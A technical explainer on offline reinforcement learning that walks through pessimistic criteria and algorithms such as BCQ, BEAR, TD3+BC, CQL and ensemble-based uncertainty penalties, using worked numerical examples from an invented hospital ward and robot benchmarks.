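Each criterion selects a different policy. Stopping early improves on the guideline in both environments, though it isn't the best policy in either. The high dose has the lowest return in the table, but its return is never far below that of the best policy.

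The return and improvement criteria pick different policies only because the value of the guideline is uncertain. If the reference were the hospital's usual practice of giving no drug, whose value is 50 in both environments, the improvement would be the return minus 50, and both criteria would pick the same policy. A large dataset gives an accurate estimate of the behaviour policy's value, so a learner that maximises the lowest return also avoids doing much worse than the people who produced the data.

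Xiao and colleagues mention a 1989 result by Gilboa and Schmeidler that anyone whose preferences under uncertainty satisfy certain axioms must rank options by their lowest expected utility. This justifies pessimism for people who accept the axioms, but a health service that would be held accountable for missed cures might care more about regret.

### Why the theorems do not carry over to neural networks

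PEVI's guarantee needs margins that hold for every state-action pair at once. A formula gives these margins for linear functions. For neural networks, Xie and colleagues describe reliable uncertainty estimates as highly nontrivial to obtain. Margins are hardest to set for pairs far from the data, where they matter most and there are no records to check whether they are wide enough.

Even where a formula exists, the margins it gives are very large. Suppose there are 100 features, one for each state-action pair, a task of 100 steps, a million trajectories spread evenly over the pairs, and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. If the unspecified constant in β is 1, every margin is about 517, although the highest possible return is 100. After the cut-off at zero, all the low estimates would be zero, so they could not be used to rank actions. Practitioners can shrink β until the algorithm works,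 but the proof then no longer applies.

The version space has the same problem. Xie and colleagues' threshold ε is at least 139 *V*<sub>max</sub>² log(|ℱ||Π|/δ)/*n*. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take so many forms that the logarithm is about 22 million. With fewer than roughly three billion records, the threshold would exclude no function. Finer measures of complexity might reduce that number, but nobody can easily determine the right threshold for a given network.

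The optimisation is also much harder than it looks from the formulas. Estimating the Bellman error already requires an inner minimisation to subtract the variance, and the learner must also search for the worst value function. With linear functions, the Bellman error has a closed form, and under some conditions PSPI's pessimistic value function does too. Jiang and Xie note that with neural networks it is less clear whether even minimising the Bellman error can be done efficiently. PSPI's theorem assumes that each round finds the exact minimum, but a typical deep-learning program takes only a few gradient steps per round, so its value function may not be consistent with the data or as low as the proof requires.

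PSPI computes its policy directly from its value functions. In each state, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of all earlier value estimates for that action. For a robot with continuous movements, computing this policy exactly would require integrating over all possible movements. Deep algorithms usually train a separate policy network instead, which only approximates the improvement step and may shift toward actions whose values the value network estimates wrongly. They also tend to keep only the latest policy, whereas PSPI returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. With a million records, the theory suggests on the order of 250 rounds.

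Xie and colleagues left benchmark tests of PSPI for future work. The best-known deep algorithms were developed separately, including BCQ and CQL, which lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions. Xie and colleagues observe that the theoretical arguments for both are sound in the tabular setting, but that the designers extended those arguments to neural networks only heuristically.

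## How does BCQ keep a policy close to the recorded actions?

BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) also limits extrapolation error, without computing a margin for every state-action pair, by ruling out actions that the data do not support. Fujimoto and colleagues published it in 2019 together with their Hopper experiments and based it on an exact rule for problems small enough to fit in a table.

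### Choosing only among recorded actions

The rule is Q-learning with a restricted maximum. For each record, the learner considers only those actions *a′* that the dataset ℬ contains for the next state *s′*:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward the new target. The same restriction applies to the finished policy, so it could not pick the worthless action in the earlier one-state example.

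If every action has a fixed outcome, one record per state-action pair is enough, so this rule has no extrapolation error and finds the best policy that uses only recorded pairs. The dataset only has to be *coherent*, meaning that every next state in it also appears with a recorded action, unless the episode ends there. Data collected as complete trajectories always meet this condition.

It follows that, from any recorded state, the learned policy matches or beats the behaviour policy. It can do better by joining parts of different trajectories. If one recorded run goes from A through C to a reward of 10, and another goes from B through C to a reward of 100, the learned policy goes from A through C to the reward of 100. The guarantee only compares the learned policy with policies that use recorded actions, so a clinician whose best treatment is missing from the records could still do better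 than the learned policy.

With random outcomes, the recorded frequencies can differ from the true probabilities, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the invented ward, the estimated survival rate for patients who breathe more easily was 100% with a second dose (ten records) and 90% without one (190 records). The rule allows the second dose because it is on record, and selects it because its estimate is higher. The rule never gives the drug to patients with strained kidneys, since no clinician did, so it avoids the other half of policy B. Suppose the true survival rate with a second dose is 75%. There is about a 6% chance that all ten patients survive. The learner would then estimate that 87% of its patients will survive, but only 70% would, compared with 73% under the clinicians. PEVI avoided this mistake by subtracting a margin of 54 points from the ten-record estimate.

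### Proposing, adjusting and selecting

A robot's data usually contain at most one action for any exact state. BCQ instead looks for actions similar to those the behaviour policy would probably take there. Estimating the probability of every possible movement is difficult, so BCQ draws samples from a model of the recorded actions. It works in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A generative model draws ten candidate actions for the state. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a recorded state and action into a short list of partly random numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action from that list and the state. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into plausible new actions. BCQ limits these numbers to between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep the proposals close to typical behaviour.
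2. **Adjust.** A perturbation network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension. Training adjusts this network to raise the Q-value, so BCQ can find slightly better actions without drawing a huge number of candidates.
3. **Select.** The policy takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.
4. **Update.** Training moves two Q-networks toward a shared target, which gives more weight to the lower of their two estimates.

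The target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{i=1,\dots,n}\Big[\lambda\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',a_i)+(1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2}Q'_j(s',a_i)\Big]$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* are the adjusted candidates for the next state, and *Q′*<sub>1</sub> and *Q′*<sub>2</sub> are slowly changing copies of the two networks, which keep the target from moving too quickly. The default λ is 0.75. Suppose the networks give one candidate values of 76 and 80, and another 60 and 100. The bracket is 77 for the first and 70 for the second, so the target uses the first, even though the second has the higher average.

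With λ at 0.75, the bracket equals the average of the two estimates minus a quarter of the gap between them. The subtraction makes the training targets slightly pessimistic, especially where data are scarce, because the estimates tend to differ more there. It applies only to the training targets. When BCQ acts, it ranks the candidates with the first Q-network alone.

The other defaults are *n* = 10 proposals in both training and use, a discount factor of 0.99, batches of 100 records, and a learning rate of 0.001. After each update, the copies move 0.5% of the way toward the current networks.

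Fujimoto and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among Q-networks could replace the generative model. They trained groups of four and ten Q-networks on expert data from Hopper, along with a policy that minimised the spread of the networks' estimates. The Q-values became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

### Between imitation and Q-learning

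With one proposal and Φ = 0, BCQ amounts to behavioural cloning because it draws one plausible action and takes it. As the number of proposals grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, BCQ becomes Q-learning because the policy can then reach any action.

A larger Φ lets BCQ choose actions further from the proposals, while more proposals let it choose rarer actions. An action that the generator produces 5% of the time has a 40% chance of being among ten proposals and a 99% chance of being among a hundred. But more proposals are also more likely to include the generator's mistakes. A bad action that it produces once in a thousand draws appears in 1% of sets of ten and 63% of sets of a thousand. If the Q-network overrates that action enough, BCQ will choose it whenever it appears.

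On expert data, raising Φ clearly lowered performance and made the Q-values less stable. The best Φ is probably larger for data with more exploration. On a simulated runner, slight changes to other settings also sometimes made the Q-values unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect this happened because the VAE had begun to propose unfamiliar actions. The policy still performed well in these runs, which they attribute to the part of BCQ that resembles cloning.

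### Early results on robots and Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues first tested BCQ on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They used the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation datasets described earlier and a set of *imperfect demonstrations*, which contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, two kinds of behavioural cloning, and DQN (deep Q-network), which needed each dimension of the action divided into ten levels.

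BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task, and it did so with the same settings throughout. It did best on everything except pure expert data, where cloning did best. On the imperfect demonstrations, BCQ performed far better than the noisy expert. A learner can beat a noisy expert simply by leaving out the noise, but cloning performed poorly on these demonstrations, so the Q-values must have helped to separate the good actions from the random ones.

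Later in 2019, Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ often performed about as well as cloning on data from a partly trained policy, and did poorly on data from a random policy. They concluded that BCQ's constraint was too strict.

Atari games have a short list of possible actions, so BCQ does not need to draw samples for them. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a cloning network *G* to estimate the probability of each action and used

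$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a:\;G(a|s)/\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a|s)\,>\,\tau}Q(s,a)$$

With the paper's threshold of τ = 0.3, the policy can choose an action only if it is more than 30% as probable as the most probable one. Setting τ to zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and raising it toward 1 leaves only the most probable action. The backup uses the same restriction.

They compared this version with four other methods on nine games. The behaviour policy was a DQN agent trained online for 10 million steps. It then recorded 10 million new steps, acting at random 20% of the time in most episodes and almost never in the rest.

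| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Standard Q-learning with a neural network | Poor |
| REM | Trains random mixtures of many Q-value estimates | Poor |
| QR-DQN | Estimates the whole distribution of returns | Better than the other two standard methods, but generally below the behaviour policy |
| KL-control | Penalises departures from the estimated behaviour policy | Often good at first, then collapsed as its Q-values diverged downward |
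| Discrete BCQ | Excludes relatively rare actions | Best on all nine games |

In most games, BCQ only matched the DQN agent playing without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues themselves describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning.

Rishabh Agarwal and others had recently reported that standard methods can do well offline on Atari. Their dataset contained 50 million steps from an agent's entire training history, so it included many different policies. The benchmark used one fixed policy with some noise, which covers fewer alternatives but is closer to the logs of a working system. These early tests are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the D4RL benchmark and most offline algorithms in use today.

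### A good action taken 5% of the time

A policy that has to match the *distribution* of recorded actions has less freedom than one that only has to stay within their *support*, as the earlier example with ten doses showed. The difference matters most when a good action is rare in the data.

Suppose that in some state the usual action is worth 50, and clinicians took a better one, worth 90, only 5% of the time. The table shows how often different rules would take the better action if the learner knew both values and the clinicians' frequencies exactly.

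| Rule | Share of the better action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5% | 52 |
| Stay within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the clinicians | 17% | 57 |
| BCQ, 10 proposals, no perturbation | 40% | 66 |
| BCQ, 100 proposals, no perturbation | 99% | 90 |
| Discrete BCQ, τ = 0.3 | 0% | 50 |
| Allow any action with a probability of at least 1% | 100% | 90 |

The *KL divergence* is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so limiting it is a form of distribution matching. The support constraint in the last row lets the policy switch completely to the better action. The continuous version of BCQ falls between these two, and where it falls depends on the number of proposals. The discrete version does slightly worse than cloning because it removes the better action, which is only about 5% as common as the usual one.

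The support constraint looks best here because the values are known. In the ward, the second dose was also a 5% action, and its high estimate came from only ten patients. With 200,000 patients in that state instead of 200, the same 5% would provide 10,000 records and a reliable estimate. The rules in the table treat both cases the same because they use only the frequency of an action. The margins of a lower confidence bound also depend on the number of records.

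### What BEAR constrains in practice

BEAR, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues derived from their error bound, aims for a support constraint. The behaviour policy's exact probabilities are unknown, so BEAR compares samples. It trains a policy network to maximise the lowest of several Q-value estimates, while keeping the average *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between recorded actions *x* and the policy's actions *y* below 0.05:

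$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})-\frac2{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})$$

The function *k* measures how similar two actions are. The MMD is large if actions within each sample resemble each other more than they resemble actions in the other sample.

With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples, the MMD behaves roughly as if the recorded actions were spread evenly over their support. In BEAR, four samples worked slightly better than ten.

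This approximation cannot work for every dataset. If the two actions in the 5% example are so different that *k* is zero between them, applying the limit of 0.05 to the exact MMD in that state would let the better action's share rise only to about 8.5%. Small samples do not help much, since a sample of four recorded actions has an 81% chance of omitting the better one. BEAR's limit applies to the average over states, so the policy can deviate more in some states if it deviates less in others. The approximation is probably more accurate when recorded actions form one continuous spread, as they often do in robot data.

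Kumar and colleagues found that a KL divergence performed worse than the MMD on data from a partly trained policy, even after they tuned the KL version by hand. This supports their choice of the MMD on those robots but does not show that the MMD enforces a support constraint. They leave finding an efficient and theoretically sound way to match supports to future research.

### The imitation term in TD3+BC

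There is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of closeness to another, according to Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore chose a very simple one. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average }|Q(s,a)|}$$

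The squared term pulls the policy toward the recorded action. Dividing the Q-value term by the average size of the Q-values keeps its balance with the squared term about the same if someone multiplies all rewards by ten. The default α is 2.5. Apart from this, TD3+BC only rescales the states so that each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset.

Every record has equal weight in the squared term, so an action that makes up 5% of the records gets 5% of the weight. In this respect TD3+BC is closer to distribution matching, but a large advantage in Q-value can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the usual action is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a better action, which makes up 5% of the records, is 0.5. Switching to the better action raises the average penalty by 0.9. If the average Q-value is 52, it also raises λ*Q* by 1.9, so the switch improves the objective. But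 training adjusts the action gradually, so it has to pass through unrecorded values in between, where the Q-values may be wrong.

A penalty on squared distance from the recorded actions can even favour actions outside the support. If clinicians gave 20 milligrams to half of their patients and 80 to the other half, the average squared distance is smallest at 50 milligrams, a dose that nobody gave. A generative model that fits these data well would generate doses near 20 and near 80.

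Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3+BC performed almost the same on simulated robots with α = 2 and α = 3, but did worse on some tasks with α = 1 and α = 4. Without the imitation term, it performed well only on some of the random datasets. A training run of the full algorithm took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL on the same hardware. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline in 2026.

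A policy with a good average score can still perform unreliably. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests, the worst of ten evaluation episodes often scored far below the average, both for TD3+BC and for the other offline algorithms. Policies trained online with TD3 varied much less. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies reach unfamiliar states and generalise poorly there, which a constraint on actions cannot fully prevent.

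### Better generators

Diffusion and flow models, which generate an action by gradually transforming random noise, are now common choices for offline policies. They can represent separate groups of actions, such as doses near 20 and near 80, more accurately than a simple VAE. Some current methods draw several actions from such a model and, like BCQ, take the one with the highest Q-value.

The same idea works with large pretrained robot policies. *VGAS* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*. After fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task, the model usually reaches for the right object but may miss it slightly. VGAS therefore samples *N* chunks from the model, and the robot carries out the one that a separate Q-network rates highest.

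The backup in VGAS likewise draws *N* chunks for the next state and uses the highest Q-value among them. Xu and colleagues prove that in a finite problem, repeating these backups converges to the true value of the policy that picks the best of *N* proposals. A neural network trained on five demonstrations has no such guarantee and can still overrate a near miss, so Xu and colleagues add a training term that favours chunks close to the demonstrated movements. They argue that lowering the Q-values of all unfamiliar actions, as CQL does, would flatten the small differences between good chunks and near misses.

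## How do CQL and uncertainty penalties lower the values of unfamiliar actions?

CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the Q-values of overrated actions and then lets the policy choose any action. BCQ and TD3+BC instead keep the policy away from those actions but do little to correct their Q-values. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented CQL as an addition of about 20 lines to existing programs. Unlike BCQ, CQL needs no model of the recorded actions.

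### Two terms added to the Bellman error

In each round of training, CQL minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big]\;+\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The squared term is the ordinary Bellman error, where *y* is the backup target computed from the previous round's Q-values. It measures error only on recorded actions, so it doesn't penalize an absurd value for an unrecorded dose, such as 400 milligrams of a diuretic.

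The next term takes states from the dataset and averages the Q-values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, which is the learned policy or something close to it. Training minimises the whole expression, so this term pushes those values down. If the policy drifts toward 400 milligrams, the Q-value of that dose starts to fall, even though the dataset contains no record of it.

The last term has a minus sign, so it raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy chooses each action exactly as often as the clinicians did, the two added terms cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that the last term has to use the behaviour policy's action frequencies, because with any other distribution the two terms would raise the value of some policy.

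The weight α sets the strength of both terms relative to the Bellman error.

### The penalty in one backup

For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the new Q-value directly:

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

Here π<sub>D</sub> is the behaviour policy, estimated from the frequencies in the data. The ratio appears because each record of an action pulls its Q-value toward the target. A rare action has few records, so the same penalty moves its Q-value further from the target.

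Suppose the behaviour policy takes the usual action 90% of the time and a rare one 10%, while the learned policy takes each half of the time. With μ equal to the learned policy, the changes relative to the backup target are:

| | Usual action | Rare action | Average under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-down term only | −0.56α | −5α | −2.78α |
| Both terms | +0.44α | −4α | −1.78α |

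With both terms, the average reduction is α times the *chi-squared distance* between the two policies, a measure of difference that weighs departures toward rare actions most heavily:

$$\chi^2(s)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a|s)-\pi_D(a|s))^2}{\pi_D(a|s)}=\frac{(0.5-0.9)^2}{0.9}+\frac{(0.5-0.1)^2}{0.1}\approx1.78$$

The next backup starts from this lowered value and subtracts another 1.78α. If the policies differ by this much in every state and γ is 0.99, the state's value is about 17α too low after ten backups, 113α too low after a hundred, and eventually 178α too low. If the policies differ in only a tenth of the states that the learned policy visits, the eventual underestimate is about 18α. Without the push-up term, the underestimate would be 100α larger in both cases, because that term adds back exactly α in every backup.

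### What the theorems bound

With only the push-down term, the objective gives a *pointwise* lower bound, meaning that the learned Q-value is at most the true one for every recorded state and every action. Kumar and colleagues prove this for Q-values stored in a table, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the dataset contains every action that μ can choose and that α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The proof also assumes that μ gives every action a nonzero probability, because the term never pushes down an action that μ cannot choose.

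The full objective gives a lower bound only on the value of the learned policy in each state, which is the average of its Q-values over the actions the policy takes. With μ equal to the policy π, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\hat V(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi}(s)-\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,\chi^2(s_t)-\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}}\Big)\Big]$$

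where *V̂* is the learned value, *V*<sup>π</sup> the true one, *R*<sub>max</sub> the largest reward, *n*(*s*) the number of records in state *s*, and *C* a constant that depends on δ and on how random the outcomes are. The sum runs along the policy's path from *s*. If the penalty exceeds the sampling error in every state, the learned value is a lower bound. With unlimited data there is no sampling error, and any positive α is enough. Four times as many records in every state halve the α that the theorem requires.

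The required α also depends on the policy. In the example above, the policy takes the rare action 50% of the time and χ² is 1.78. If it took that action 15% of the time, χ² would drop to 0.028, and α would have to be 64 times as large to cover the same sampling error. If the policy is identical to the behaviour policy, the penalty is zero for any α, so the estimate is an ordinary one that can be too high by chance.

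A bound on the policy's value is weaker than a bound on every action's value, because an average can be too low while some of its parts are too high. Suppose both actions in the example are worth 50, the task ends after one step, and α is 5. CQL then values the usual action at 52.2 and the rare one at 30. The policy's estimated value is 41.1, which is below 50 even though the usual action is overestimated. Kumar and colleagues accept the weaker bound because bounding every action would lower the estimates more than necessary. As in the bandit proof, a pessimistic learner only has to avoid overestimating the policy it picks.

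The weaker bound can fail when the policy changes but the Q-values do not. If the policy switched entirely to the usual action, its estimated value would be 52.2 and its true value 50. In this example, the estimate exceeds the true value only if the new policy takes the usual action more than 90% of the time, which is how often the behaviour policy takes it. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove the bound for the full algorithm only if each new policy stays close to the distribution used in the last penalty. In practice, they train the policy network with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-network's.

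The CQL paper extends the lower bound to linear functions, where α must also be large enough to offset the error from fitting the backup with a linear function, and the bound applies to an average over recorded states. It also extends the bound to neural networks, but only for single small gradient steps during which the network behaves almost like a linear function. A rigorous analysis of CQL with deep networks is left to future work.

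### A rare action with many records

In the tabular setting, the policy with the highest CQL value maximises estimated return minus α times the discounted sum of its chi-squared distances from the behaviour policy. Kumar and colleagues use this to show that, with high probability, this policy performs at worst slightly below the behaviour policy. The allowance for sampling error shrinks with more records per state and grows with the chi-squared distance.

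Take the second dose in the ward, which 5% of the patients who were breathing more easily received, with an estimated survival rate of 100% against 90% for the rest. If *p* is the share of such patients to whom the policy gives the drug, CQL maximises

$$90+10p-\alpha\,\frac{(p-0.05)^2}{0.05\times0.95}$$

The best *p* is 29% with α = 1 and 100% with α = 0.25 or less. For a fixed α, the best *p* is the same whether that 5% is ten patients or 10,000. In this respect, CQL's penalty resembles BCQ's restriction more than PEVI's margin.

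Kumar and colleagues describe a modification that would divide the difference μ − π<sub>D</sub> by the number of records of the action, so that the penalty disappears as data accumulate. The version they tested does not count records.

### The versions used in practice

Instead of fixing μ in advance, the standard version chooses the distribution with the highest average Q-value plus *entropy*, a measure of how spread out it is. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to *e*<sup>Q(s,a)</sup>. Substituting it turns the penalty into a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum:

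$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

Suppose a state has one recorded action with a Q-value of 10 and one unrecorded action with a Q-value of 12. The log-sum-exp is 12.13, and subtracting the recorded action's 10 gives a bracket of 2.13. Minimizing the bracket lowers the unrecorded action's Q-value with a weight of 0.88 and raises the recorded action's with the same weight. If the unrecorded action had a Q-value of 5, both weights would be below 0.01, because the penalty acts most strongly on unrecorded actions whose Q-values are high relative to the recorded action's.

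The bracketed term is also the loss that behavioural cloning would use to train a policy with probabilities proportional to *e*<sup>Q</sup>, so a very large α makes CQL imitate the data. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

The program can't sum over every movement a robot could make, so it estimates the sum by drawing ten random movements and ten from the current policy and weighting them. For a robotic hand with 24 joints, these estimates vary a lot from draw to draw. Kumar and colleagues found that training on this hand was steadier with a variant that uses the previous policy instead of all possible movements.

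Another variant adjusts α automatically. The user sets a limit τ on the bracket, and the program raises α while the bracket is above τ and lowers it toward zero while the bracket is below. On one of the benchmark's mazes, this raised the success rate to 53%, from 21% with α fixed at 5. But τ itself needs tuning. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10 on data from human demonstrations, Q-values exceeded one million in several cases. Kumar and colleagues could see both failures in the Q-values of recorded actions, so they could choose τ without running the policy.

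### The experiments of 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on the D4RL datasets against behaviour cloning, BEAR, SAC without any safeguard, and two versions of BRAC, a method that penalises distance from an estimated behaviour policy. On simulated robots with data from a single policy, CQL scored about as well as the best of these. It did far better on most of the mixed datasets. With random and expert data combined, it scored 91 on Walker2d and 111 on Hopper, while no other method scored above 12 on either. A policy constraint based on an estimate of the behaviour policy works poorly when the data come from two very different policies.

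In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by joining parts of recorded routes. CQL reached it in 61% and 54% of attempts in the two medium mazes and about 15% in the large ones. No other method succeeded in any of these mazes, except BEAR, which reached the goal in 8% of attempts in one medium maze. When trained on human demonstrations of a robotic hand twirling a pen, the better CQL variant scored 56 and behavior cloning scored 34. On a larger dataset that adds data from a cloned policy, cloning scored 57 and CQL scored 40.

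The Atari experiments used random samples from the training history of a DQN agent. With 1% of that history, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the better of two standard methods scored 384. With 10%, CQL did best on three of five games. These results made CQL a standard baseline, but they predate TD3+BC and most of the methods people now compare it with.

The experiment closest to the theory compares each method's average estimate of its policy's value with the discounted reward that the policy actually collected. Positive numbers mean overestimation:

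| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL without push-up | BEAR | Lowest of 2 Q-networks | Lowest of 20 Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +66 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |
| Mixed, from a training run | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | +4 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated the policy's value on all three datasets, and the push-up term brought the estimates closer to the true values, as the theorems predict for the tabular case. The term also raised scores on two datasets and barely changed them on the third. The test covers only one robot, and it averages over states, so it cannot rule out overestimates in particular states.

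Kumar and colleagues also compared recorded actions with the best of several random ones, using expert data from Hopper. BEAR's Q-network rated the random action higher, by a margin that grew during training, and its policy eventually deteriorated. Errors in BEAR's Q-values can thus still pull the policy toward the limit of what its restriction allows. CQL's Q-network generally rated the recorded action higher.

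### Backups along recorded trajectories

CQL subtracts its penalty again at every step, so long tasks can produce estimates far below the truth. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem by changing the backup. Their algorithm, CPQL, uses stretches of up to five consecutive recorded steps and works backwards through each one:

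$$G_i=r_i+\gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,Q\big(s_{i+1},\pi(s_{i+1})\big)+\lambda\,G_{i+1}\Big]$$

*G*<sub>i</sub> is the target for step *i*, and with λ = 0 it is the ordinary backup. A larger λ bases the target more on what happened after the recorded next action and less on the Q-value of an action the policy would have chosen. Peng and Williams proposed this backup in 1994 for online learning, where it is often criticized for not converging to the best policy's values. When Q-values are stored in a table, it converges to the value of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise.

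That bias is useful offline because the data determine the behaviour policy's value better than any other policy's. CQL also penalises the mixture less. In the example with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), setting λ to 0.5 halves the reduction per backup from 1.78α to 0.89α, and the long-run total from 178α to 89α. Kim and Oh prove that the mixture's estimated value is a lower bound if α is large enough, and that the mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy when the penalty outweighs the sampling error. These theorems apply to the mixture, but the algorithm's policy network represents only the learned component of it.

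Tests of CPQL used 29 D4RL datasets and five random seeds. On the 15 datasets for simulated walking and running robots, CPQL averaged 83, compared with 67 for CQL and 80 for the best other method. On the six maze datasets, it averaged 66 and CQL averaged 51, although CQL scored higher on one of them. CPQL also maintained its scores on Walker2d at small values of α, where CQL's scores varied sharply.

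Some of the improvement depends on which CQL results are used for comparison. On random data from HalfCheetah, CPQL scored 39 and Kim and Oh's own run of CQL scored 18, but the 2020 paper had reported 35 for CQL. The benchmark's datasets may have changed between the two CQL runs. Kim and Oh also warn that one-step backups can be better when the data are poor, because a larger λ makes the estimates depend more on a poor behaviour policy. However, CPQL still scored higher than CQL on the three random datasets they tested.

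### Disagreement between Q-networks

CQL lowers the values of actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data, whether or not the estimates are uncertain. Other methods try to measure the uncertainty, often from the spread among the estimates of separately initialised Q-networks. BCQ's targets also use this spread.

Taking the lowest of *N* estimates turns this scatter into a penalty. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the lowest of two is on average 0.56σ below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.5σ and the lowest of 500 about 3σ. In the 2020 comparison, even 20 networks overestimated Hopper's values by thousands or more. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that taking the lowest estimate does work with enough networks, though Hopper needed as many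 as 500.

An and colleagues found that so many networks were needed because the networks were too similar. If their estimates all rise in the same direction as an action moves away from the data, the lowest estimate rises too. An and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalises networks for having similar slopes with respect to the action. This reduced the number of networks needed for Hopper to 50.

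Disagreement between the networks fails as a signal of uncertainty when they all make the same mistake, which can happen because they share data and an architecture and may extrapolate alike. Suppose three networks estimate the value of a 400-milligram dose at 88, 90 and 92, and the true value is −50. Subtracting three standard deviations from the mean still leaves about 85. CQL would push this estimate down anyway, because its penalty does not depend on disagreement. Sharing training targets can also undermine the penalty. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) construct examples where networks trained toward one shared low target end up with effectively optimistic estimates, and they recommend separate targets for each network.

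Many algorithms already train two Q-networks, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the gap between their estimates to measure uncertainty. They subtract β times half the gap from the mean of the two estimates, which gives the lower estimate at their setting of β = 1. Before each backup, they move the policy's action a short distance in the direction in which this value rises fastest, and use the moved action in the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leads to actions with less uncertainty, but it can also do the opposite. If the mean rises by 5 for each unit of movement and half the gap rises by 2, the lower estimate still rises by 3, so the action moves toward greater disagreement. With only two networks, the estimates may also be close by chance for an action that neither network was trained on.

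### Uncertainty in a learned model

In deep model-based methods, the policy trains on simulated experience from networks that predict the next state and the reward. The policy can exploit errors in these networks, for instance by finding a movement that they wrongly predict will throw the robot forward. Two methods from 2020 include an uncertainty penalty in the simulated experience.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues, in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

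$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted reward, λ is now the weight of the penalty, and *u* estimates how wrong the model may be. If *u* is always at least the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised simulation is a lower bound on its real return. In practice, each network in a group predicts a spread of possible next states, and *u* is the largest spread any of them predicts.

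*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues) measures how far apart the networks' predicted next states are. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to a final state with a very low reward. Below the threshold there is no penalty, so the policy can use well-modelled regions freely, but it can also exploit errors that keep the distance just under the threshold.

The table compares the signals in three invented cases. In each of them, the policy strongly favours the action.

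| Signal | 5% action with 10,000 records | Common action with very random results | Unrecorded action on which all networks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of policy to data frequency (CQL) | Large penalty | Small penalty | Large penalty |
| Disagreement between Q-networks | Small penalty | Small penalty | Small penalty |
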